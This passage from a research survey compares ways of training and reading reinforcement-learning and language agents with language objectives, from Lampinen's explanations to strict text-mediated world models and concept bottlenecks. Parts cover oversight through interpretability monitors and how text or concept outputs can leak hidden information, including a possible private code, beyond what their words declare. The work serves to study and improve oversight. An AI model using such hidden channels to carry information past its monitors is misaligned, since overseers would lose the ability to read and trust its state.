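A further experiment shows that, besides speeding up learning, explanations can determine which of several equally successful strategies an agent learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in rooms where the target had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to earn the same reward. At test time they separated the features, giving one object a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and a fourth no unique feature.

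Agents trained without explanations chose the uniquely coloured object 55.4 per cent of the time, the uniquely shaped one 24.2 per cent and the uniquely textured one 15.4 per cent. Other agents trained in the same rooms with explanations that mentioned only one dimension. They chose by that dimension 95.5 per cent of the time when it was colour, 87.5 per cent when it was shape and 86.2 per cent when it was texture.

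This is the best evidence in the literature that a language objective can change behaviour as well as what a decoder can recover. The rewards, rooms and network were the same in all three groups, and only the words differed. The policy used the feature that the language head was describing, although nothing required it to, and why it did so is a separate question. The experiment used three training runs per condition in a small grid world, but the effect is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 3 percentage points in the condition with explanations.

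It is less clear that the prediction target has to be language. Lampinen and colleagues concede that other targets highlighting the same abstract features could probably have the same effect. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) found that agents behaved more like people when trained to predict representations of human-written task descriptions than when trained on synthetic descriptions. But training on short programs that generated the tasks had a similar effect when the programs used learned abstractions. The content of the target seems to matter more than whether it is in words.

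### STRAT: a running description of the agent's own state

An explanation of why a choice was right concerns the task. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents to describe their own situation at every step. Their method, STRAT, has a head that produces five short lines:

- the agent's position and the direction it faces
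- the goal, such as "near purple square"
- the current subgoal
- the last action, and whether it brought the agent closer to success, took it farther away or made no difference
- what the agent is carrying

This state trace has 90 tokens. A fixed template supplies 66 of them, and the other 24 are content slots that can vary. If yₜ,ₗ is the correct token at position ℓ at time t, and hₜ is the vector that the policy reads, the loss is

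L_ST = average over t and ℓ of −log p(yₜ,ₗ | hₜ)

Nasir and colleagues add the language prediction loss, with a weight of 1.0, to the loss of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard model-free method). The head predicts all 90 tokens in parallel, so the word it predicts in one slot doesn't depend on the word it predicts in another. The loss is averaged over all 90 tokens, but once the head has learned the template's fixed words, only the 24 tokens in the content slots still contribute. The weight of 1.0 then amounts to about 0.27 on the average error in those slots.

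Nasir and colleagues tested the method on 60 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of generated grid worlds, with ten training runs per task. The agent sees a five-by-five window of a nine-by-nine grid and isn't told the goal or the rules by which one object turns into another. For example, it might have to hold a blue key that appears only after it picks up a red ball. It gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds. The researchers sorted the tasks into four families of 15.

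| Family | What the agent must do | STRAT compared with PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Equal, both succeed |
| Go-hold | Create the object by walking or picking things up, then reach or hold it | Better on all tasks |
| Beside | Create the object in the same way, then put it beside another | Better on 40 per cent, neither learns the rest |
| Align | Line up two objects as a step towards creating the goal object | Neither learns any |

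The gains therefore appear on tasks of medium difficulty. PPO already succeeds on the easier tasks, which leaves no room for improvement, and on the hardest tasks the agent reaches the reward too rarely to learn from it, regardless of what it can describe.

Nasir and colleagues removed some lines of the trace and retrained the agent on two Go-hold tasks to find out which lines mattered. The goal and subgoal lines alone did not help, with a mean return of about 0.1 on one task and a collapse on the other. Removing the position line also hurt badly. An agent with only the position and action lines and an agent without the action line both did well on both tasks, and on the second task both had a higher mean return than the agent with the full trace. These results support the conclusion that position matters most and the agent can do without the goal lines, which is narrower than Nasir and colleagues'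 conclusion that every part of the trace is needed.

The likely reason is how much the agent must remember to predict each line. The learning curves are for single tasks, which suggests that each agent trained on one task at a time. Its goal would then never change, and the head could memorize the goal line without using the agent's state. The agent's coordinates change constantly, and a five-by-five view doesn't always reveal them, so the agent has to keep track of its moves. This fits Nasir and colleagues' summary of earlier work, that auxiliary tasks help most when the target matters for the task and the current observation doesn't reveal it.

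As in the odd-one-out experiments, it is also unclear whether the wording itself helps. The words "I am at position" are identical in every trace, so filling the 24 slots is much like doing 24 separate classification tasks. Nasir and colleagues did not compare the trace with plain numerical labels for the same facts.

### How easily a probe can read the facts

Nasir and colleagues also measured how the training changed the representation. They froze 40 checkpoints from each training run and fitted probes to the vector that the policy takes as input. A probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish a fact that is easy to extract from one that the probe can recover only with a lot of data, so they used minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

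The procedure sends the labels in blocks. The first block is 0.2 per cent of the data, and each later block doubles the amount sent. Before each new block, the probe trains on everything sent so far, and the cost of the block is the number of bits that the probe's predictions leave unexplained:

cost = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | their vectors, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

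Here n₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. Compression is the number of bits needed with uniform guessing divided by the number needed with the probe. For a yes-or-no fact over 1,000 steps, uniform guessing needs 1,000 bits. If the probe needs 200 bits, compression is 5. Compression is higher for facts that the probe learns from fewer examples.

Over training, probes on STRAT's states achieved steadily better compression for whether the target was in view and which phase of the plan the agent had reached, while probes on PPO's states did not. Nasir and colleagues report a similar pattern for position, direction and inventory. Those three are lines of the trace, so reading them from the state confirms that the head's training worked. The trace doesn't include whether the target is in view, so the fact that a probe can read it more easily suggests that the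 objective organised the state beyond the facts in the trace.

Where STRAT succeeds and PPO fails, the probe results may instead reflect that success, since an agent that learns to solve a task spends more time near the target and has more reason to represent it. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their other measure of representation, the number of dimensions the state uses, which stayed high with STRAT and collapsed with PPO. Comparing the two methods on the Placed tasks, where both succeed, would separate the effect of the language objective from that of solving the task.

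Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) separate the two somewhat better in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four predators to catch two prey on a grid. Each agent learned to describe the prey in its view in simple terms such as "North" or "South East", and the error in those descriptions also trained the network that encoded its observations. Agents that learned the language but never sent a message did better than agents that neither learned it nor communicated, so the benefit must have come from how learning the language changed their networks.

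Toquebiau and colleagues also found that the internal vectors of their language-trained agents clustered by description, with "North East" between "North" and "East". The silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.59 for these agents and 0.06 for agents whose messages only had to resemble the embeddings of a pretrained language encoder. The clusters add little evidence because the decoder had learned to produce those same descriptions.

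### A readable account at no extra cost?

Nasir and colleagues claim that the trace shows people what the agent believes as it acts, and that it requires no extra computation. The added computation is indeed small, because the head is one small network attached to a vector that the agent computes anyway. An overseer could watch the five lines change as the agent moves. Dynalang's head does not allow this, because it outputs mostly padding once the text has stopped.

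The training requires more than the claim suggests. It needs a simulator that provides the agent's coordinates and the hidden goal, and a plan for each task, which Nasir and colleagues compute by working backwards from the goal through the rules. A robot in a real home would have none of these.

The word "believes" is harder to defend. The labels come almost entirely from the simulator's true state, so training rewards accuracy about the world, not faithfulness to the latent state. Nasir and colleagues don't report how often the predicted trace is correct, or whether it stays faithful when the agent is mistaken. Their evidence that the state is readable comes from the separate probes. The trace is also limited to a list of facts fixed in advance, so if an agent avoided a corner of the grid because of something it had learned there, the trace could not include that reason.

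### When predicting text makes the agent worse

Agents built on language models provide another test of the general idea because their observations are already text. The natural way to train language prediction into them is to have the parameters that choose actions also predict the text of the next observation. This training has had mixed results.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *diff History for Neural Language Agents*, fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 (127 million parameters) to play the dungeon game NetHack by imitating a scripted bot. Some agents received a full description of the game at every step. Others received a "diff history", in which a standard programming tool lists only the lines that have changed since the previous step. When the researchers also trained the agents to predict the next observation, the mean score rose elevenfold for the full-text agents and fell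 by 42 per cent for the diff-history agents.

The table shows these scores beside those of PaW, a later method applied during reinforcement learning (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*). ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the last row averages scores on seven sets of questions that the agent answers using a search tool.

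| Agent and task | Measure | Actions only | With text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piterbarg and colleagues, full text | NetHack score | 31 | 344 |
| Piterbarg and colleagues, diff history | NetHack score | 1,885 | 1,094 |
| Lu and colleagues, ALFWorld | Success, per cent | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, WebShop | Success, per cent | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| Lu and colleagues, question answering | Average score | 43.9 | 44.8 |

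A plausible reading of the NetHack result is that predicting observations helps an agent find the relevant parts of a long, repetitive description, but distracts it when the input has already been reduced to those parts. The NetHack agents learned by imitating a fixed set of games, and even the improved full-text agent scored less than a fifth as much as the best diff-history agent.

Lu and colleagues got consistent gains only after restricting what the model had to predict. Text observations contain product codes and random strings that no agent could foresee. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Its gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, so it is largest for unpredictable tokens. They replaced this loss with 1 − p, whose gradient has size p(1 − p) and is small for those tokens. They also dropped tokens the model already predicted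 confidently, trained only on steps where the agent had been uncertain what to do, and reduced the weight of the loss as the agent's rewards rose.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, went further and selected the parts of each observation worth predicting. They split an observation into pieces, such as sentences or product listings, and score each piece c by how well it alone accounts for the agent's next response u:

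s(c) = log π(u | history, action, c) / |u|

Only the pieces of an observation that score well above its average become prediction targets. Ran and colleagues report steady gains from predicting only these pieces, whereas predicting the full observation was unstable and sometimes made the agent perform worse than reinforcement learning alone. This is a drawback if the goal is describable states, because the objective that best helps the agent act covers only what the agent already treats as useful, and an overseer may want to know about the rest.

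In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies to generate both actions and text about plans, object locations and movements. Learning both at once, from separate examples, raised success on simulated manipulation tasks by only 1.9 percentage points, while learning the text first raised it by 5.4. Chen and colleagues suspect that simultaneous training lets the model handle text and actions with largely separate parameters, so it forms a good representation but doesn't use it to choose actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also puts text prediction before the policy's own training.

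### What model-free agents leave open

Most of these agents are model-free, including Hermann's, Lampinen's, Nasir's and Toquebiau's. The NetHack and robot agents learned by imitation. Some of them predicted the next image or observation, but only as an extra training signal for the network, and no policy learned from those predictions. This limits what their results can show about an agent like Dynalang in three ways.

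A language loss may help Dreamer less than it helps a model-free agent. A model-free agent with rare rewards has little else to learn from, while Dreamer's world model already learns from images, rewards and its own forecasts at every step. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) provides some evidence that an extra loss helps less when the agent already learns well without it. Its agents had to track a hidden state, and an extra loss for predicting the true state added almost nothing where PPO had already recovered it. The benefit grew where the learner was weaker or the problem more complex. However, image reconstruction didn't make up for the lack of explanations in Lampinen's agents, so a Dreamer-style decoder would not necessarily make explanations redundant.

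Another difference is that in these model-free agents, reward and language train the same network together, so the policy can change the features that the language head is shaping. Dynalang's actor has to use the state its world model provides. The confounded odd-one-out experiment may give the same result in an agent like Dynalang, or the actor may rely on colour because the state represents colour too.

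Finally, none of these agents had to describe a future it had only imagined. STRAT's trace describes the current step and the last action, and Lampinen's sentences describe the object in front of the agent or the choice it has just made.

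## The case for reading the agent afterwards without changing it

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, agents came to choose objects by whichever feature their training sentences mentioned. This influence is a good reason to train agents on language, but it makes such training a poor way to find out what an agent learns by itself. If a jointly trained agent always names the bottle's room correctly, its state may hold the location because remembering bottles earns reward, or only because the language loss trained it to.

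With a stop-gradient in front of the language head, answers that beat guessing can only come from what the agent stored during its own training. Wrong answers are informative too. If a capable decoder cannot tell which room the bottle is in from the state of an agent that performs well, the agent can probably do its job without storing that fact, which an overseer would want to know. Joint training would have hidden this by making the agent store the fact.

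The stop-gradient also lets someone add a new kind of question later by training only a new decoder, without retraining the agent.

### Questions for an agent that only explores

Das and colleagues built the fullest example of this approach. Their simulated L-shaped room holds between 2 and 20 objects drawn from 50 kinds, such as chairs, teddies and basketballs, in ten colours and three sizes. The objects and their positions change at random in every episode. The agent sees a small first-person image and has 900 steps to move around. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited them all, the rewards reset. The reward does not depend on an object's kind or colour.

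The decoder that answers questions about the room is an LSTM, a recurrent network. It starts from the agent's memory vector h, takes in the question, runs for 12 steps and picks a one-word answer. Das and colleagues scored only the answer at the last step of the episode, when the object the question asks about may be out of view, so the agent must have kept the information in memory.

They compared three agents with the same basic network, an image encoder feeding an LSTM that chooses actions:

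- The plain LSTM agent learns only from the exploration reward.
- The CPC agent (the full name is action-conditional contrastive predictive coding, or CPC|A) has an extra network that starts from h, receives the agent's actions and runs up to 16 steps ahead. A classifier then has to distinguish the frame that the agent went on to see from frames taken from elsewhere in the training data.
- The SimCore agent has the same extra network, but a generative model has to produce the pixels of the future frame.

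Two further agents give low and high reference points for the scores. The question-only agent receives blank images, so its accuracy measures how well the questions can be answered by guessing. The "No SG" (no stop-gradient) agent is trained on the errors in the answers, as is its decoder, and Das and colleagues treat this agent as an upper bound.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

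| Question | Question only | LSTM | CPC | SimCore | No SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the green object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many of these as of those? (two types) | 49 and 70 | 53 and 70 | 50 and 70 | 56 and 73 | 51 and 76 |
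| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

### Good exploration without the facts

The SimCore agent received no training signal from the answers, yet answers read from its state are correct about twice as often as guesses. Learning to predict future pixels was enough for its state to retain much of what the agent had observed.

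The plain LSTM agent matters more for the argument about joint training. It earned a high reward, which means it visited every object in the room more than once and had seen everything it needed to answer the questions, but its state held almost none of that information. On shape, colour and nearby objects, it did no better than an agent that saw blank images. It did better than guessing only on counting, perhaps because the number of objects in a room affects how long an agent should keep searching.

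The CPC agent's results support the same point. The CPC and SimCore agents earned the most exploration reward, but the CPC agent answered questions about as poorly as the plain LSTM agent. Evidently, an agent can find objects without remembering that the green one was a teddy.

The No SG agent answered 96 per cent of shape questions correctly. An overseer who asked it about shapes would get accurate answers but would probably learn little about why it turned left and not right. Das and colleagues did not test whether its policy used the shapes. Agents can explore well without remembering shapes, so joint training may have added information that the agent did not need for exploring. The paper also does not make clear whether the No SG agent had a predictive loss of its own, which could account for part of its score.

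On existence questions, the jointly trained No SG agent scored 60 per cent, against 72 for SimCore and 63 for guessing. Das and colleagues suggest that the different question losses and the exploration task competed. Over all nine question types, joint training was only 3 percentage points ahead of SimCore, about as much as results varied between runs. It was clearly ahead on shape (24 points) and on the two types of question about nearby objects (11 and 13 points).

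### How much depends on the decoder

A low score could also mean that the decoder was too weak to extract what the state contained. To check this, Das and colleagues varied the number of steps the decoder ran before answering. With SimCore's state, accuracy rose as the steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell. With the plain LSTM agent's state, no decoder did better than chance, so having too few decoder steps doesn't explain that agent's low score.

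The experiment also shows that a shallower decoder would have produced a lower number than 72 per cent from the same state, so that figure does not measure how much SimCore's state contains. Das and colleagues conclude that only the differences between agents are informative.

A decoder that runs for 12 steps can also compute part of the answer itself. This hardly matters for shape questions, since the room is random and the decoder can't work out what the green object is unless the state holds that information. For counting questions, though, the state might hold a rough list of the objects and the decoder might count them, so SimCore's 57 per cent on counting colours doesn't show that its state represents a number.

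A poor score doesn't prove that information is missing, either. Das and colleagues reconstructed a top-down map of the room from each agent's state, and the CPC agent's map was better than the plain LSTM agent's. But the CPC agent answered questions no better, even when they changed how they chose the false frames for its training. Its state evidently held some information about the layout that the question decoder could not turn into words.

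Das and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had merely memorised combinations of colour and shape. They removed some combinations from its training questions. The decoder might learn from questions about blue cars and green tables, for example, but never from one whose answer was a blue table. On the held-out combinations, it scored well above chance with SimCore's state, though somewhat below its score on the combinations in training. This suggests that colour and shape are separable in the state, so the decoder can combine them in new ways. Das and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial because it comes through the decoder. The agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, with all settings unchanged.

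### When the extra gradient damages the agent

The exploration agents all earned high rewards, including the No SG agent, so letting the gradient through did no great harm there, but it can harm other agents. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model with two billion parameters. The model takes in camera images and an instruction, and a separate action network uses its internal layers to choose movements. They added a head that predicts an affordance map, a heat map of where the gripper will next touch something. The head does not produce language, so the study tests how an auxiliary gradient can affect an agent and does not test descriptions.

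The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks in four groups.

| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Head, gradient reaches the pretrained model | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Head behind a stop-gradient, feedback weights start at zero | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
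| Head behind a stop-gradient, feedback weights start at random values | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

When the auxiliary gradient reached the pretrained model, the policy did worse than with no head. Most of the drop came on the Goal tasks, which depend most on understanding the instruction. An and colleagues infer that the gradient damaged the language understanding the model had gained in pretraining. The Object tasks need little of that understanding, and success on them rose to 100 per cent.

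The best version, at 96.2 per cent, is not an agent that the head left alone. The stop-gradient protects the pretrained model, but the head's internal features r flow back into the policy through a learned matrix W:

v′ = v + W r

Here v is the visual information that the action network would otherwise have used. When W started at random values, the action network learned to depend on r. In preliminary experiments, setting r to zero at test time lowered the score on the Goal tasks by 28 percentage points. When W started at zero, it stayed very small, and the policy averaged 93.6 per cent. In a similar version that also started from zero, removing r at test time made no real difference.

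The fairest comparison for a head that only reads the state is therefore between 93.6 per cent with the gradient blocked and 85.5 per cent with it open. This comparison is still uncertain, because the 85.5 comes from a preliminary configuration and An and colleagues trained each version only once. But the direction of the effect is probably real, because an earlier run showed an even larger drop on the Goal tasks, from 94 per cent to below 32.

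It is less clear how far the result applies to agents like Dynalang, whose world model mostly trains from scratch and so has no pretrained understanding for a new loss to damage. A language loss may also do less harm than a heat-map loss to a model that first learned from language. But language objectives can still be harmful, since text prediction lowered the scores of the NetHack agents that received a compact history. The risk is greatest for agents that start from a large pretrained model.

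### Reading finished models in 2026

Researchers still use frozen models to find out what information a world model keeps. *H-JEPA* (2026) trained a world model with several levels of latent state, froze it, and fitted small networks to recover numbers, rather than sentences, from each level. In a maze with a simulated ant robot, the second level kept the robot's position but discarded the 27 numbers describing its body. If a training loss had required the second level to report the body's state, the experiment could not have shown what that level discards on its own.

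Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a network to turn a finished language model's internal vectors into text, scoring the text by how well the vectors could be reconstructed from it. They used the network to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes such translation as tractable and as a basis for monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Lindsey considers the work more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

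### The reply from the joint-training side

Someone who favours joint training can argue from the same table of answers. The SimCore agent also had an auxiliary objective, pixel prediction, which reshaped its state and raised the accuracy of the answers from 31 to 60 per cent. Only the plain LSTM agent learned from the task alone, and questioning it reveals almost nothing. An engineer who wants a readable agent therefore has to choose some objective that makes its state richer, and needs a reason to exclude language.

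There are two arguments for the stop-gradient. The first is that a pixel loss doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which facts the model will learn, whereas a question-answering loss teaches the facts on a list that someone wrote, and the same list is then used for the test. The second is that Dreamer-style world models already predict pixels, so reading the state of such an agent requires no further change to its training.

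A more practical reply is that overseers need to know about the agent they have, not one that different training would have produced. If a language loss causes a robot's state to hold an object's shape, the overseer can still read the shape from it, and gets 96 per cent of shapes right instead of 72 per cent. This reply is convincing if the overseer wants to use the agent to learn about its surroundings, but less so if the overseer wants to explain the agent's choices, because the extra facts may not affect those choices.

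Joint training can also produce a better agent, as it did for Lampinen's agents and with STRAT's state traces. Without it, these agents would have kept representations that were of little use to them or to anyone reading them. An engineer could still train with language and add a second decoder, behind a stop-gradient, to read out facts that the training sentences don't cover. Nasir and colleagues' probe for whether the target was in view came close to this.

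Finally, the stop-gradient keeps the decoder's training from changing the agent, but the decoder can still guess answers from the question alone. The question-only agent got 63 per cent of existence questions right, and 70 per cent on one type of comparison, without seeing the room. SimCore's 73 per cent on that comparison is therefore little evidence about its state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own method, whose training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

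## The case for forcing predictions through text or named concepts

Deleting the language heads discussed so far from a finished agent would not change how it acts, because its actions don't depend on their output. On the third view, a description explains an agent only if the agent's later computation has to pass through it. Gao and colleagues developed this idea for text, and other researchers have pursued it with lists of named concepts, such as whether there is a mug in the scene.

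### Stateless, leaky and strict designs

Gao and colleagues train language models to predict what a text game will print next. The history hₜ contains every observation and action so far, aₜ is the next action, and oₜ₊₁ is the text that the game prints in reply. A hat marks text that the model generates, and ŝₜ is the model's own written summary of the history. They compare three designs:

- Stateless: ôₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | hₜ, aₜ)
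- Leaky: ŝₜ ∼ p(· | hₜ), then ôₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | ŝₜ, hₜ, aₜ)
- Strict: ŝₜ ∼ p(· | hₜ), then ŝₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | ŝₜ, aₜ), then ôₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Suppose the game mentioned a bottle in the living room thirty steps ago. A leaky model can omit the bottle from its summary and still predict it correctly on entering the living room, because it can look back at the history. A strict model has only the summary, so it loses that information if the summary omits the bottle.

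In Dreamer's first three versions, the past can affect later predictions only through the latent vector (h, z), so they satisfy strict mediation for that vector. Dynalang also satisfies it for its latent vector, but not for the words its language head produces, because its predictions and actions can use anything in the vector, including information the language head would not express.

### What accurate prediction proves

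Gao and colleagues' case rests on a contrast between two propositions. Proposition 2, the easier to prove, states that a leaky model can predict perfectly while its summary contains no information about the history. For example, the model can write the same fixed string every time and predict from the history alone. Because the string is constant, its mutual information with the history, I(ŝₜ; hₜ), is zero. This fails in a strict model, whose predictions would then depend only on the action.

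By Proposition 1, a strict model that predicts perfectly for every history and action has a sufficient summary, meaning that the history adds no further information about the next observation. Suppose two histories have the same summary but lead to different next observations after the same action. The model predicts from only the summary and the action, so it makes the same prediction for both histories and must be wrong about at least one.

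This argument works if the model always writes the same summary for a given history, but it can fail if the model samples its summaries. Suppose the bottle is certainly in the kitchen after one history, and equally likely to be in the kitchen or the living room after another. The model could write "kitchen" after the first history and choose either room with equal probability after the second. Averaged over that random choice, its predictions are perfect in both cases. But the summary "kitchen" doesn't show whether the bottle's position was certain, so the history would still add information. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by having the model always write its most probable text.

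Their Proposition 4 is more robust, because it scores each summary separately. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the next observation and the model's prediction from the particular summary it wrote. Then

I(oₜ₊₁; hₜ | ŝₜ, aₜ) ≤ ε

The left side is the information about the next observation that the summary has lost. The proof splits ε into two nonnegative parts. One is the error from giving the same summary to histories that should lead to different predictions, and it equals the left side. The other is the error from predicting badly given the summary. The lost information therefore cannot exceed ε. In the coin-toss example, ε is large, as it should be. Gao and colleagues report other scores in their experiments, so they don't give a value for this bound.

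Here, a summary is sufficient if it contains enough information to predict the next observation. While the agent is in the kitchen and the living room is several moves away, a summary that leaves out the living-room bottle can still be sufficient. The model needs information about the bottle only when it predicts further ahead.

Proposition 3 concerns such longer predictions. A strict model has the same kind of input in a rollout as in training, namely a summary and an action. A leaky model trains with the real history but must run on a history made of its own predictions. For strict models, Gao and colleagues bound the error in the state after m steps by

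Lᵐ ε₀ + η(1 − Lᵐ)/(1 − L)

where ε₀ is the error of the first summary, η is the error that each step adds, and L is the factor by which a step multiplies existing errors. The bound stays finite as m grows only if L is below 1, which depends on what the model has learned and not on the strict design. If the model puts the bottle in the wrong room and nothing corrects it, the error persists at every step, as with L = 1, and the bound grows by η per step.

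### Training a model to write its own state

Text consists of discrete words, so the error in a predicted observation cannot flow back through a summary as a gradient. Gao and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, adapting GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to one prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Ordinary GRPO extends a single prompt, so the history would stay visible while the model wrote its prediction. Their version uses a separate prompt for each stage and builds a tree of samples. The model writes four summaries of one history, four next states from each summary, and four predicted observations from each next state, for a total of 84 texts.

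Only the 64 predicted observations can be compared with what the game actually printed. Each next state receives the average reward of its four observations, and each summary receives the average reward of its four next states. A summary therefore scores well if the predictions generated from it tend to be right. Each text's reward is compared only with the rewards of texts generated from the same parent.

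The main reward, R_obs, is the F1 score of the facts in the predicted observation. F1 combines the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect. If the state is validly formatted, the total reward is

R = R_obs + 0.1 (R_dedup + R_abl + R_sup)

If it isn't, the model gets half of R_obs. R_dedup penalises facts that repeat or contradict each other. R_abl is the share of facts whose removal makes the prediction clearly worse. R_sup rewards the next state for containing the facts that appear in the predicted observation. Gao and colleagues compute all of these from text, without the simulator's hidden state.

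### Results on two text games

The experiments used TextWorld, a generator of cooking games with up to 12 rooms, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school-science tasks. The state score below compares the model's written state with the true facts that the game needed to print the next observation. The table gives F1 scores for the hardest predictions, which need at least 4 such facts in TextWorld and at least 30 in ScienceWorld. The models have 0.5, 4 or 32 billion parameters.

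| Benchmark and model | Observation, stateless | Observation, leaky | Observation, strict | State, leaky | State, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5B | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
| TextWorld, 4B | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32B | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5B | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| ScienceWorld, 4B | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
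| ScienceWorld, 32B | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

TextWorld is the cleaner test. The leaky and strict models predict observations about equally well, but the strict models' states are 21 to 30 per cent better, as the propositions suggest. The leaky models' states still contain a lot of information, which is consistent with Proposition 2 because it shows only that a leaky model can ignore its state.

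The largest gain, from 0.365 to 0.574 with the 4B model in ScienceWorld, is harder to interpret because the better states may come partly from better training. The strict model learned from trees of samples, and the leaky one from ordinary GRPO. In this setting, the strict model also predicted observations twice as well as the leaky one, and better than the stateless model, which Gao and colleagues had expected to set the upper limit.

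The strict models' advantage grows when they predict several steps ahead. With the 4B model in TextWorld, the state score after one step was 0.305 for the strict design and 0.290 for the leaky one. After nine steps, the scores were 0.210 and 0.106. The strict score was then about twice the leaky one, but most of the state was still wrong or missing.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test control or planning. No policy uses the states, so the experiments don't show whether the states are relevant to choosing actions. An agent that chose its actions from the full history could ignore its summary, just as a leaky model can. The summaries also use a fixed vocabulary taken from the simulator, with entries such as at(P, kitchen) for the player's position, so they can express only what that vocabulary covers. The state score is biased against memory, because a true fact about a bottle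 two rooms away counts as an error if the next observation doesn't depend on it.

### Information that the words do not declare

Strict mediation guarantees that the text contains the information, but not that a person will find it by reading. The propositions hold for any set of strings that distinguishes different histories, including a private code.

The reward experiments show that the readable form depends on what else is rewarded. When Gao and colleagues trained the 4B model in TextWorld only to predict observations accurately, it scored 0.733 one step ahead, as well as any other version, but most of its states broke the required format. Enforcing the format lowered the score to 0.685. The score recovered to 0.730 only when they also rewarded states for containing the facts in the predicted observation, and the nine-step score rose from 0.345 to 0.541.

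In a published example from the finished strict model, the player has just walked from a bathroom into a corridor. The state correctly places the player in the corridor and leads to a prediction of a corridor, while the leaky model still predicts a bathroom. But the strict state also contains an odd entry, fried(cookbook), though the printed history never mentions a cookbook. It is unclear from this example whether the entry is a harmless error or whether the later stages have learned to use such entries for something else.

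Researchers who work with named concepts call this problem leakage. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a list of concepts chosen by people and then computes its answer from those predictions:

c = f(x), y = g(c)

A bird classifier might predict "black wings" and "medium-sized" before naming the species. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that such concept predictions can carry much more information than their names suggest. They trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using images that contained neither. The correct answers were always "no", so they could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities told odd from even with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. It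 had learned to use differences in those probabilities, which depend on how much each digit looks like a four or a five.

In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. When those two agree, they decide the answer, and when they disagree, the third quantity decides it. The model was scored on the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Using only the true values of the two concepts, a quarter of such pairs are ties, so the best possible score is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained the whole model jointly, it scored 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also encoded the third quantity. Adding a spare unlabelled output did not prevent this, and neither did removing correlations between the concepts in a separate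 experiment.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of arbitrary yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about an image, so replacing probabilities with yes-or-no values is only a partial fix. Text can also carry unintended information. A state that lists ten facts can list them in 10! orders, so the order alone could carry almost 22 bits, and the format rules in Gao and colleagues' training don't restrict it. Nothing suggests that their models use the order this way. An easy check would be to shuffle or reword the facts before the next stage reads them, since a model that relies on what the facts mean should predict equally well afterwards.

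### Named concepts inside a Dreamer agent

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) adds a concept bottleneck to DreamerV3, between the latent state (h, z) and every component that takes that state as input, including the policy. The concepts are objects that may be present in a scene, such as a bowl or a wine glass.

For each concept i, a small network computes two vectors from the latent state, one for "present" (eᵢ⁺) and one for "absent" (eᵢ⁻), and a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The bottleneck passes on the mixture

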